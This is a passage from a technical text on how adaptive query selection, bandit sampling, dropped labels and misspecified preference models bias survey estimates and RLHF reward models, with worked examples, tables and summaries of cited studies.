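Danaf and colleagues extended the argument to choice answers because earlier studies disagreed about whether adaptive choice surveys give reliable estimates. They set three main conditions for ignoring how the queries were chosen. The first queries must not depend on the person's preferences. The researcher must keep every answer that influenced a later query. The preference model must be correct, including its account of how people's tastes differ.

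They tested this on 10,000 simulated people choosing monthly travel plans. Each person saw 16 menus of three plans and could decline them all. The plans differed in price, access to public transport, access to bike sharing and the number of taxi-style trips. The first two menus were random. From the third menu on, a program estimated each person's tastes from their earlier choices and offered the three of ten candidate plans with the highest estimated utility.

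Danaf and colleagues then estimated the population's tastes twice, once from all the menus and once without the first two. The table shows the average value of public transport and the constant, which is the value of having any plan at all, both in hundreds of dollars a month. The true averages in the simulated population were 0.996 and −0.507.

| Last menu used | Transport, full history | Transport, first two menus dropped | Constant, full history | Constant, first two menus dropped |
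|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.960 | 1.911 | −0.501 | 0.994 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 1.331 | −0.491 | −0.185 |
| 5 | 0.973 | 1.182 | −0.497 | −0.154 |
| 8 | 0.983 | 1.041 | −0.516 | −0.264 |
| 16 | 0.985 | 1.001 | −0.507 | −0.417 |

With the full history, the final estimate for transport is within one standard error of the truth. Without the first two menus, the estimate starts at 191 dollars a month, almost twice the true value, and falls to 100 dollars after fourteen menus. The error shrinks because later menus depend more and more on choices that are still in the record. But the estimated constant is still more than four standard errors from its true value, and the estimated spread of tastes for public transport is too small. A researcher who checked only the average value of transport would wrongly conclude that the missing menus no longer mattered.

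A smaller example shows where the error comes from. Suppose half of all people accept a transport plan 80 per cent of the time and the other half accept it 20 per cent of the time. A company offers everyone a plan, then makes a second offer only to those who accepted. People accept 68 per cent of the second offers, because four-fifths of those who receive one belong to the keener half. A researcher who had only the second offers would take 68 per cent for the population average, which is 50. A researcher who also had the first offers could see that the second group is unusually likely to accept.

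The full record helps only if the model can use it. A model that assumes everyone has the same acceptance rate would estimate that rate at 56 per cent from all the offers together, because people who accept more often account for more of the offers.

The direction of the error also depends on the selection rule. In another simulation, Danaf and colleagues offered people the plans most similar to the one they had last chosen. Dropping the first two menus again made public transport look too valuable, but this time it pushed the constant down at first instead of up. Researchers therefore have no standard correction they can apply without knowing the rule. Danaf and colleagues also warn that they have not proved in general that the error shrinks with more menus. They generated the choices from the same kind of model they fitted, so the simulation tests the argument about missing data but doesn't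 show how often real people meet the third condition.

Danaf and colleagues misreport Hauser and Toubia as finding that ACA biases estimates downwards. Hauser and Toubia found an upward bias in the estimates for individuals, and a downward bias of 41 per cent when they fitted one set of partworths to answers from people with different tastes. Danaf and colleagues also attribute Hauser and Toubia's bias to leaving ACA's initial ratings out of the estimation. This may explain part of it, since ACA uses those ratings to choose questions. But the estimates in the two-feature example are still too high, even though it has no initial ratings and keeps every answer.

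### Checks on a reward-model pipeline

A developer can use these conditions to look for where labels go missing. At the start of a project, for example, the developer may label some random queries, use these seed labels to train the model that selects later queries, and then discard them, perhaps because the labelling instructions have changed.

If all labellers share the same tastes and the preference model is correct, a developer who discards the seed labels loses only the information in them, because the later answers are valid evidence by themselves. Zhao and Jun's planning algorithm even deliberately discards the answers that guided its selection. Discarding the seed labels is harmful when they reveal individual tastes and the selection rule then gives different labellers different queries. The developer then needs the seed labels to interpret the later ones, as with the second offers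 in the transport example.

If a developer lets labellers answer "about the same" but removes those answers before training, the reward model can also overestimate the better answer's lead. Suppose labellers perceive the true lead plus some logistic noise, and call it a tie whenever the perceived lead is less than 1 in either direction. If the true lead is 1, 50 per cent prefer the better answer, 12 per cent prefer the worse one and 38 per cent report a tie. With the ties removed, the better answer wins 81 per cent of the remaining comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry estimate of its lead is 1.43. By the same calculation, a true lead of 3 becomes 3.89.

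Removing ties distorts the reward even when the queries are random. Adaptive rules that favour close comparisons make the distortion worse, because close comparisons produce more ties and small leads grow by a larger percentage. Under some other assumptions about how ties arise, removing them is harmless, but it is impossible to tell from the filtered data which assumption is right. It is safer to keep the ties and fit a model with three possible answers.

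The developer should also check what data the selection rule uses. In Melikidze and colleagues' system, the uncertainty estimates started from an existing reward model whose training data were separate from the new labels. Using the older data this way is harmless if they contain no information about the current labellers' individual tastes. It would be a problem if a company used each customer's past ratings to decide which comparisons to show that customer, then trained the reward model on the comparisons alone. The company would have to include the ratings in the fit or choose the comparisons without them.

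Splitting the data can have the same effect. Danaf and colleagues give the example of a travel survey that alternates between urban and suburban trips and chooses each question using earlier answers about both. A researcher who estimates a separate model for each kind of trip leaves out half of the answers used to choose the questions. A similar problem would arise if a developer used one adaptive process to choose comparisons about both helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a separate reward model on each.

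If the complete history is too large to use, Danaf and colleagues suggest estimating the population's tastes from a subset of people whose histories are complete. A developer can also test the whole pipeline on simulated labels by generating answers from a known reward function, applying the real selection rule and all the real filters, and checking whether the final fit recovers the known rewards. This test can reveal a problem with missing history only if the simulated labellers have different tastes from one another.

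### Sampling that follows the leader

Many bandit rules direct more samples to whichever option looks best, which causes a bias in the opposite direction from utility balance. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, and each rating equals the chatbot's true quality plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A developer collects one rating of each, then one more of whichever is ahead. The table shows the average error.

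| | After one rating each | After the extra rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that was ahead | +0.56 | +0.28 |
| Chatbot that was behind | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Either chatbot, over all repetitions | 0 | −0.14 |

The extra rating halves the leader's upward error, but the other chatbot's downward error stays the same. Each chatbot is ahead half of the time, so its average rating is 0.14 too low in the long run.

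Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this negative bias occurs under a wide class of rules that favour options with high averages. They also explain why it doesn't contradict the winner's curse. In the table, the chatbot that was ahead is overrated by 0.28 even after the extra rating, as the winner's curse predicts. But a different chatbot is ahead in different repetitions, and the negative bias is the error in one particular chatbot's rating, averaged over all of them.

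New data correct errors in whichever feature the researcher measures again. Following the leader means measuring the feature that looks more valuable again, which corrects overestimates but leaves underestimates in place. Utility balance has the opposite effect because the researcher again measures the feature that looks less valuable, so any overestimate of the other feature remains.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the bias in an option's average:

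bias = −Cov(average, number of samples) / expected number of samples

In the chatbot example, the covariance is 0.21 and the expected number of ratings is 1.5, so the formula gives −0.14. The formula also shows that adaptive sampling is harmless when an option's average is uncorrelated with how often the developer samples it.

Shin and colleagues call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners, because the negative bias applies only when the option and the stopping time are chosen in advance. Stopping when results look good biases the estimate upwards. If people approve of a chatbot's answers half of the time, and a developer collects ratings until the first approval, the observed approval rate will average 69 per cent. Picking the option with the best results also pushes its estimate up. A developer who samples the leading option, stops once its lead looks clear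 and then reports its average may therefore overrate it.

The selection rule in the chatbot example uses only recorded ratings, so it can be ignored in the likelihood. The simple average is the maximum likelihood estimate, but it is still biased. This bias fades more slowly under some rules than others. Nie and colleagues simulated a greedy rule, which always samples the current leader, on two options with true means of 1.0 and 0.75 and unit noise. The bias was −0.32 after 16 samples and still −0.2 after 1,000, because an option whose early samples were low might never be sampled again.

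Something similar could happen in RLHF when developers update the chatbot and the reward model in turn. If early labels happen to undervalue a good style of answer, the chatbot will produce it less often, and labellers will have fewer chances to correct the mistake. A reward model has some protection, because it can learn about a feature from other answers that share it.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

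An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. For adaptive data, its usual justification requires a condition called stability, which Lai and Wei introduced in 1982. Stability means that as the experiment grows, the number of samples from each option approaches a number that doesn't depend on chance. When two options are equally good, some sampling rules never meet this condition. Early luck may give an option most of the samples in one run and far fewer in the next. The errors in that option's average then don't follow a normal distribution, however long the experiment runs.

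Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, proved that nine bandit rules are unstable. All nine belong to a family designed to limit the worst-case loss from choosing poor options. In simulations, averages from these rules weren't normally distributed, so ordinary confidence intervals can contain the true value less often than they should.

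An older rule, UCB1, is stable. It adds a bonus of √(2 ln T / n) to each option's average, where T is the total number of samples and n is the number from that option, then samples the option with the highest total. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated how much bias remains. For two equally good options with unit noise, their formula puts each average too low by about

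0.5 / √(2 ln T)

standard errors. This is 0.12 standard errors after 10,000 samples and 0.10 after a million, so collecting a hundred times as much data barely helps. The bias does shrink in absolute terms, because the standard error itself gets smaller.

For most purposes this distortion is small. If the errors are otherwise normal, a bias of 0.12 standard errors means the whole interval falls below the true value 3.3 per cent of the time and above it 1.9 per cent of the time, instead of 2.5 per cent each. The total is still close to 5 per cent, and Wang and colleagues prove that the largest effects cancel in two-sided tests. One-sided tests are affected more. For example, a developer who tests whether a chatbot falls below a required standard would fail an acceptable one slightly too often.

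The problem can be much worse in models with many features. According to *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025), intervals that remain valid under any adaptive rule must be wider by a factor of order √(d ln T), where d is the number of features in a linear model and T is the number of ratings. With the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2 and 100,000 numerical ratings, this factor is about 94, ignoring constants, which would make the intervals too wide to be useful. If the sampling is stable, the ordinary intervals are valid.

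### What weighting can repair

A standard remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each observation by the probability that the rule would select it. Suppose the extra rating goes to the leading chatbot with probability 0.9 and to the other with probability 0.1. A rating of 5 then counts as 5/0.9 ≈ 5.6 if it goes to the leader and 5/0.1 = 50 if it goes to the other. A chatbot that isn't selected contributes 0. The expected contribution is 5 for either chatbot, so the weighted average is unbiased, but individual contributions vary widely.

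Nie and colleagues measured the effect of this variation with a rule that usually picks the option with the highest average so far, but picks at random 10 per cent of the time. Weighting removed the bias, but the weighted estimate had a mean squared error 2.4 to 4 times that of the ordinary average. They also tried taking two samples at each step, using one to guide selection and the other for estimation. This raised the squared error by 23 to 35 per cent because it left half of the data out of the estimate.

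Their method puts the selection probabilities back into the likelihood by conditioning on the sequence of options that the rule picked. With the same rule, it reduced the squared error by 6 to 48 per cent and removed over 90 per cent of the bias. The researcher must know the selection rule exactly and add random noise to it while collecting the data, so the method can't correct an existing dataset.

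Weighting is more useful when the preference model is wrong. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (2025) explains that it is not obvious what a wrong model fitted to adaptive data estimates, because the mix of queries changes over time. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for public leaderboards, where people compare answers from pairs of language models and a Bradley–Terry model ranks them. An unweighted fit gives more influence to the pairs people see most often. If the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong, two sampling rules can produce different rankings from the same preferences, even with unlimited data. Weighting gives every pair equal influence, so the ranking no longer depends on the sampling rule.

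Such rankings can be very uncertain. In October 2026, the top model on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, a public ranking site, could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. Sargent and colleagues therefore combine weighted human answers with predictions from a language model judge, and use the human answers to correct the judge's errors. In simulations, this reduced evaluation costs by up to 53 per cent at the same precision.

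Their method requires the platform to know the probability of every choice it makes, and to keep that probability above a fixed minimum for every pair of models. They also prove that if the probability of showing a pair falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimator can learn its win rate at the usual speed. A fixed language model judge doesn't remove this limit when human answers are noisy. Rules that always pick the highest-scoring query can't use weighting, because they give every other query a probability of zero.

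The selection probabilities also have to stabilize over time. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, show that they may never do so when the selection rule relies on a wrong model. For example, LinUCB, a popular rule that fits a linear reward, can keep switching between different ways of sampling. Guo and Xu recommend rules whose probabilities change gradually with the estimates, since a sharp cut-off can turn a small error into a large shift in sampling.

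Weighting is harder to apply to reward models than to leaderboards, because a reward model's training set may contain each pair of answers only once, while a leaderboard shows the same pairs of models repeatedly. Suppose a developer generates 30 answers to each request, which makes 435 possible pairs, and collects 10,000 labels. The developer labels the highest-scoring pair 90 per cent of the time and a random pair otherwise. The highest-scoring pairs get a weight of about 1.1, and nearly all of the 1,000 or so random ones get 4,350. The weighted fit would then depend almost entirely on the random labels, and the developer would lose most of the benefit of adaptive selection.

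## What happens when the preference model is wrong

The argument for ignoring how queries were chosen relies on the preference model being correct. If the model is misspecified, what it learns depends on which queries the developer asks, as in the example of the handle on large and small bags. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this dependence.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose x measures how detailed an answer is, from 0 to 1, and detail adds x² to the answer's true reward. Each query shows a labeller two answers that differ only in detail, one at x and one at 0, and the labeller states as a number how much better the first one is. That number equals x² plus an error that averages zero. The reward model, however, assumes that detail adds βx, a straight line. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) introduce the problem with the same curve and line in *Characterizing the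 robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*.

Least squares sets β to the average of x³ over the queries divided by the average of x². For queries spread evenly from 0 to 1, these averages are 1/4 and 1/3, so β is 0.75. The mean squared error over the whole range is 0.0125, the lowest possible for a line of this form.

An adaptive rule that picks the most informative question would instead always query x = 1, because if the line were correct, the information a query gives about β would be proportional to x². The answers there average 1, which gives a β of 1 and a mean squared error of 0.033. Collecting more labels at x = 1 doesn't reduce this error, and the labels don't reveal it either, because the fitted line passes exactly through the only point queried.

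| Queries | β | Error over the range 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.0125 |
| Half random, half at x = 1 | 0.94 | 0.024 |
| One in ten random, the rest at x = 1 | 0.99 | 0.032 |
| All at x = 1 | 1 | 0.033 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.059 |

With the correct model, βx², queries at x = 1 alone would give a β of 1 and the right reward everywhere.

A poorly fitted line can change which answer wins. An answer with x = 0.5 gains 0.25 from its detail. Suppose a rival has no detail but is better because it has some other quality worth 0.4. The line fitted to evenly spread queries gives the detailed answer 0.375 and ranks the two correctly, but the line fitted to the adaptive queries gives it 0.5 and ranks it above the rival.

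A short experiment could miss the problem. If the labellers' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected error after n labels is about 0.033 + 0.083/n for the adaptive queries at x = 1 and 0.0125 + 0.25/n for evenly spread ones. After four labels the adaptive queries have the lower error, 0.054 against 0.075, so a researcher who stopped there would report that adaptive selection saves labels. The errors are about equal after eight labels, and after 100 the adaptive queries have more than twice the error.

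### How the bias grows

Sloman and colleagues measure active learning bias when the number of queries is large. It is the proportion by which the adaptively trained model's expected loss on the target distribution exceeds that of the best model of the same form. In the line example, the bias is 0.033/0.0125 − 1, or 167 per cent, if the loss excludes the labellers' errors.

In the first simulations, the true curve was quadratic, and the learner fitted a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic, using 100 queries in each of 1,000 experiments. With the quadratic and cubic models, queries chosen for information gain reached the lowest achievable loss sooner than random queries did. With the straight line, they led to a higher loss than random queries. The cubic model was more flexible than necessary but showed no lasting bias.

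The bias was larger when the model was further from the truth. Sloman and colleagues had expected a worse model to cause harm by leading to worse queries, but this can't explain their linear results. In linear regression the best queries don't depend on the answers, so the learner chose the same kind of queries however curved the true function was. Those queries led to more error when the function was more curved. In the line example, if the true reward lay halfway between x and x², the extra error from asking only at x = 1 would fall from 0.021 to 0.005.

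With choice questions, a wrong model also influences which queries come next. Guo and Xu describe bandit rules that can settle on different outcomes in different runs when the model they rely on is wrong, so two developers could use the same procedure with the same labellers and end up with different rewards.

The experiment by Sloman and colleagues that comes closest to reward modelling used simulated choices between gambles. Each query offered a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, or nothing at all, and the learner chose from 200 such gambles. Its model was a simple version of expected utility theory, in which a gamble with probability p of gaining G and otherwise losing L is worth

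pG^α − (1 − p)L^α

and a logistic formula turns this value into a probability of accepting. The learner had to estimate only α. In one set of simulations people behaved this way. In another they followed cumulative prospect theory, a more realistic account in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses.

No value of α can reproduce that extra weight on losses. The model values an even chance of gaining or losing 10 dollars at exactly 0 for every α, so it predicts that a person will accept half of such offers. Someone with an α of 0.5 who gives losses twice the weight of gains, and doesn't distort probabilities, would accept only 17 per cent of them.

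When people followed expected utility theory, adaptive queries learned faster than random ones, and both ended near the lowest possible loss. When people followed prospect theory, adaptive queries had a systematically higher loss over the 200 gambles. Worse misspecification again tended to come with more bias, although the relationship was weaker than in the linear simulations.

Sloman and colleagues also found that a wrong model does less harm if it assumes noisier answers. In the linear case, raising the assumed noise tenfold eliminated the bias. The improvement was nearly the same when they repeated the simulations with queries chosen under the original noise level, so it came from the model's vaguer predictions, which overlap more with the truth, and not from better queries.

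This protection is of limited use for a reward model. Sloman and colleagues scored the probabilities the model gave to new answers, and that score penalizes a wrong prediction less if it is vague. Reinforcement learning, however, uses the reward itself, and in the line example β would be 1 under any assumed noise level. A Bradley–Terry reward model also has no fixed scale. If a developer divided each reward difference by ten in the formula, training would tend to make the rewards ten times as large to compensate.

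How much a small modelling error matters is a separate question, which Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied for rewards learned from demonstrations. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behaviour can produce a very large error in the reward. Their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a smoothness condition, they also proved a reassuring result:

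average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood curves as the parameters change. If we treat each comparison as a demonstration, informative queries increase this curvature, which tightens the bound. But the average on the right side of the bound is taken over the situations in the data, so a rule that selects queries where the model is most wrong loosens the bound.

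### Simulated moral preferences

Moral judgements are a hard case for adaptive selection, because psychologists don't agree on what form the model should take. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) discusses surveys that ask people which of two patients should get a kidney. A survey may describe each patient by the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and their number of elderly dependents. Someone might care about dependents mainly when the patient is young, and a model that weighs each feature separately and adds the results can't represent this.

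Keswani and colleagues simulated 50 people in each setting. They fitted a linear model to up to 50 comparisons per person and tested it on 1,000 others. One of their two active methods picks the comparison closest to the model's decision boundary, much like utility balance. The other uses information gain. When people had stable, linear preferences and answered without noise, both methods beat random selection in every case.

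The advantage shrank or disappeared when the simulated people used small decision trees instead of adding up weights. With few features, both active methods tended to be about as accurate as random selection or less accurate. With many features, information gain was slightly ahead after 30 comparisons. When people's weights depended on combinations of features, the active methods helped only if there were few such combinations. The active methods also lost their advantage as people relied on more features missing from the model.

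In other simulations, people changed their preferences after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. For example, some began to judge by a single feature, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, information gain often recovered and overtook random selection. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often matched or trailed random selection for the rest of the interview. They were still choosing queries partly based on answers that no longer reflected the person's preferences.

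The effect of noise depended on where it entered the simulated person's decision. When Keswani and colleagues added noise after the person had worked out both utilities, information gain kept its lead even at high noise levels, while the boundary method became no better than random selection. When the person's weights varied from one question to the next, neither active method had an advantage at nearly every noise level. This is probably because larger differences between the options no longer make an answer more reliable. If every difference between two patients doubles, the average difference in utility doubles, but so does the variation caused by the changing weights.

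These people were all simulated, but real people are also inconsistent. Keswani and colleagues cite a kidney study in which participants went against their usual choice 10 to 18 per cent of the time on certain repeated comparisons.

In these simulations, misspecification mostly brought active selection down to the level of random selection, whereas Sloman and colleagues found that it made active selection clearly worse than random. Interview length may explain part of the difference. Fifty comparisons are few for a model with up to 15 features, and in the line example the adaptive queries are ahead while labels are scarce. The two methods might therefore score equally after 50 comparisons but not after 5,000.

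### Why a larger network is only a partial solution

A neural network can easily fit x², so replacing the line with a network removes the misspecification in the line example. If a network can represent the true reward and people answer as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, any selection rule that covers all the relevant cases will lead to the same rewards given unlimited labels. But a network lacks the line's ability to extrapolate, so with labels only at x = 1, it could predict almost anything at x = 0.5.

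The network still has to give each answer a single score. Suppose labellers prefer answer A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time, but are evenly split between A and C. No set of scores can reproduce all three results. If the developer has each pair labelled equally often, the best fit scores A 0.32 above B and B 0.32 above C, so the model predicts that A beats C 65 per cent of the time. If the developer never has A and C compared, both gaps are 1 and the prediction is 88 per cent. Uncertainty sampling would tend to skip that pair, because the prediction is already far from 50 per cent. A larger network would have the same problem, and a similar problem arises when a network gives a single score to an answer that different people value differently.

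### Weighting the labels

Developers can use inverse propensity weighting during training to correct for unrepresentative queries. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out how to do this when a rule selects from a fixed pool. Dividing each label's loss by its selection probability isn't enough, because the rule never asks the same query twice and the pool changes after every choice. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N queries, they use the weight

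1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the rule chose that query. Suppose the pool has 1,000 queries and the developer will label 100. If the first query was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random selection, its weight is 0.19. If it was a tenth as likely, its weight is 9.1. Under random selection every weight is 1, and the weights also approach 1 as the developer labels the whole pool.

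For any fixed reward model, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target distribution, as long as every query in the pool had some chance of being selected. It can also be more precise than the unweighted average. If a rule selects queries in proportion to their loss, the weights cancel the differences in loss, and every label contributes about the same amount. A rule designed to find informative queries will only roughly match this ideal, and a poor match makes the estimate noisier.

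In the line example, whether weighting reduces the error depends on the number of labels. Suppose one query in ten is random and the rest are at x = 1. Correct weights make the queries at x = 1 count for almost nothing, because the target distribution is spread evenly over the whole range. The weighted estimate therefore relies almost entirely on the random queries. With 1,000 labels, 100 queries are random, and weighting lowers the expected error from 0.032 to about 0.015. With 50 labels, only five are random, and the weighted error is more than 0.07, about twice the unweighted error.

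Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting improved linear regression, where every label affects the whole line. For neural networks, where a label mainly affects predictions for similar inputs, weighting made no difference or worsened the results. They attribute this to overfitting. A network with few labels fits its training data too closely, so its training loss is too low. Active selection tends to pick difficult cases, which raises the training loss and partly cancels this error. Weighting removes that benefit.

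*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation on a type of network that overfits very little. If overfitting were the reason, weighting should have helped these networks, but it didn't. Murray and colleagues think the trade-off between bias and variance explains the results better. On this view, a flexible network has little bias for the weights to remove, and removing it doesn't make up for the variance they add. Either way, a developer who fine-tunes a whole network should not expect weighting to help by default. Weighting is more promising for the small linear models on fixed text vectors that Zhao and Jun used to test adaptive selection.

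### Labels chosen for another model

Developers often replace a reward model but keep its labels. If those labels were chosen adaptively, they reflect where the old model's predictions were uncertain, whereas randomly chosen labels are equally representative for every model. Keswani and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lowell, Lipton and Wallace as evidence that adaptively selected data is tied to the model used to select it and can generalise poorly.

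A narrow source of answers can cause a related problem. Melikidze and colleagues say their Qwen pairs produced a poor reward model because every answer came from the training distribution of those two models.

There is also evidence that information about individual labels can carry over from one model to another. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) calculated a weight for every comparison in a public dataset to make a Gemma reward model with 9 billion parameters less biased towards style. The same weights worked for Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly for a Llama model. They reweighted an existing dataset and did not choose new queries, so their result suggests only that some comparisons are useful to many models.

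### Surface cues

Reward models commonly have the style bias that Wang and colleagues were trying to reduce. They report that people chose the longer answer in 56 to 63 per cent of comparisons in open datasets, and that reward models turn this mild tendency into a strong one. At 60 per cent, the Bradley–Terry formula would justify a reward only 0.41 higher for the longer answer based on length alone.

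Wang and colleagues tested their models on RM-Bench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, each written in plainer and richer styles. The original model picked the correct answer 87.6 per cent of the time when that answer was longer or had more formatting, but 42.4 per cent of the time when the incorrect answer had the richer style, which is worse than guessing.

This is not strictly misspecification, because a network can represent a reward that ignores length. But the result is similar, because length is a shortcut that works well on the training comparisons and fails on others. Adaptive selection may not correct this bias. If every network in an ensemble has learned to favour length, they may all give a long, wrong answer a 90 per cent chance of beating a short, correct one. Like pair 3 in the three-pair example, this query scores zero for both disagreement and information gain,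 so neither rule would select it and reveal the mistake.

Wang and colleagues used a different method to find the relevant comparisons. They sampled many slightly different versions of the trained network and measured how the loss on each training comparison covaried with the loss on each part of RM-Bench. They used these covariances to calculate how much weight to give each comparison, then retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points to 56.6 per cent on the hard cases but fell by 14.0 points on the easy cases, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

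Part of this gain comes from Wang and colleagues using RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to measure the improvement. On RewardBench 2, which they did not use for the weights, accuracy fell by 1.4 points, so the method reduces reliance on style without making the model better at everything. It also needs a benchmark that already exposes the bias, but adaptive selection is often most attractive in fields without one.

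### When the chatbot outgrows its labels

Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot's answers, so the labelled answers may stop matching them even if they matched at first. Suppose an answer's true reward is 4x(1 − x), where x is again its level of detail. The best level is 0.5, and beyond it answers become tedious. If the chatbot's early answers range evenly from 0 to 0.5, a linear reward model fitted to numerical comparisons between them will have a slope of 2, so it will always predict a higher reward for more detail. As training pushes x from 0.5 towards 1, the predicted reward rises by 1 while the true reward falls from 1 to 0. Comparisons between answers ranging evenly from 0.5 to 1 would have given a slope of −2.

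Machine learning researchers call this overoptimisation. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat it as misspecification combined with a change in the target distribution. The reward model that best fits the early chatbot's answers is generally not the best fit for the later chatbot's, so the standard procedure may miss the best chatbot even with unlimited labels and training.

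Ackermann and colleagues propose reweighting the old comparisons to resemble the new chatbot's output. The weight of a comparison is the probability that the new chatbot would write both answers, divided by the probability that the old one would. These weights quickly become extreme, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). If two answers have 50 tokens each and every token is 5 per cent more probable than before, the weight is 1.05 to the power of 100, or about 130. In the error bound they prove, a maximum weight ten times larger requires a hundred times as many labels for the same precision.

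They therefore raise each weight to a small power, 0.001 in their main experiments, which moves it towards 1. A comparison that has become a billion times less probable under the new chatbot still keeps 98 per cent of its weight. The corrected reward model is therefore trained on nearly the original data unless the change in probability is enormous.

The full method alternates between training the chatbot and refitting the reward model on the reweighted comparisons. With a summarisation model of 1 billion parameters, it raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent, averaged over three runs. With 6.9 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 64.9 to 79.8 per cent in a single run. The gains were smaller for general chat. In these experiments, a larger reward model both supplied the labels and judged the results.

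The method also changes the penalty for straying, because Ackermann and colleagues move its reference point forward at each stage. They tested this change separately in one run of each version:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 59.6% |
| New reference point, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new reference point accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points gained by the two-stage version. Each version was run only once, so the remaining point could be chance. The experiment is good evidence for the whole procedure but weak evidence that the weights correct the reward model. Just weakening the usual penalty did not match the full method, so the position of the reference point seems to matter as well as the strength of the penalty.

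Computing the weights also requires the probability that the original chatbot would write each labelled answer. A developer who takes answers from 30 models would need these probabilities from every one of them. If an adaptive rule chose the pairs, the correct weight would also have to account for the rule's selection probabilities, which Ackermann and colleagues did not need to consider.

New labels on the current chatbot's answers avoid both requirements. For this reason, Oh and colleagues describe online training as a way to reduce the mismatch. An adaptive rule can still choose among the new answers, but it should not replace them with old answers merely because the old ones look more informative.

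### Changing which queries to ask

Mixing in random queries is the simplest precaution, but without weights it barely changes the fit. In the line example, making one query in ten random lowers β only from 1 to 0.99, and making half of them random lowers it only to 0.94. Random queries are more useful for testing the model. At x = 0.5, the line fitted to adaptive queries predicts 0.5, but the true value is 0.25. With the same noisy labellers as before, 16 answers at that point would be enough to make the gap two standard errors. The developer would then know to change the model, which they could not learn from more labels at x = 1.

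Random queries also make weighting possible. A developer could use an unweighted fit while labels are scarce, keep a random sample out of training, and compare weighted and unweighted fits on that sample once it is large enough.

A selection rule can also favor representative queries directly. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) divides the error on the target distribution into the error of the best possible model, the error from not finding that model, and a term for how the two interact. In the line example with queries at x = 1, these are 0.0125, 0.0208 and 0. The choice of queries can't reduce the first term. In more complicated models, the third can be negative, so the two errors partly cancel.

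Tang and colleagues multiply a query's information gain by a factor that falls when the query would make the training data less like the target distribution. A second version also favours queries where the errors are likely to cancel. To estimate which queries these are, it trains another model that fits the same answers but makes different predictions elsewhere. They tested both versions on fitting a straight line to a curve, locating the sources of a signal, and measuring how a drug moves through the body. The second version had the lowest error in all three tests when the model was wrong.

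In two of those tests, however, its queries were also the least representative of the target distribution, so something besides representativeness must matter. Cancelling errors don't fully explain the results either. The interaction term should be zero for a straight line fitted by least squares, yet the method also helped in the test that used one. Its queries in that test must have produced a line closer to the best one.

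The target distribution would be hard to specify for a chatbot, because it includes answers the chatbot will write only after training on the reward model. A developer could approximate it with the current chatbot's answers and update the approximation at each stage. None of the three tests involved comparisons or language models, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for RLHF.

Another approach is to ask about features that earlier data neglected. In simulations of a robot arm, Merker and colleagues found that discarding unreliable beliefs about such features increased the reward by 13.0 per cent after five queries, compared with standard information gain. The largest improvement was 30.8 per cent, after four queries. In a study with 12 people, the new starting beliefs also led to better rewards after ten queries, although the researchers told the robot which feature had been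 neglected.

This method corrects bad starting beliefs, but the robot only asks about features already on its list. If it wrongly classes a well-taught feature as neglected, it throws away good information. A feature missing from the list, as in the simulations by Keswani and colleagues, is a harder problem because the robot can't aim a query at a feature it doesn't represent. Someone has to notice that the robot's predictions keep failing on a random set of comparisons and work out what those failures have in common.

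## What happens when labellers disagree

When labellers want different things, a single reward model fitted to all of them is misspecified, even if each labeller follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Hauser and Toubia had the same problem when they fitted one set of partworths to a whole group of respondents, and adaptive questions made it much worse.

### Asking about the feature people value less

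Suppose a bag's handle and logo are each worth between 10 and 50 points to a buyer, with every value equally likely and the two values independent. Each feature is then worth 30 points on average. Buyers answer without error. Under utility balance, each buyer first compares a bag that has only the handle with a bag that has only the logo. The next question is about whichever feature the buyer values less. A buyer who values the handle at 40 points and the logo at 20 gets a question about the logo and answers 20.

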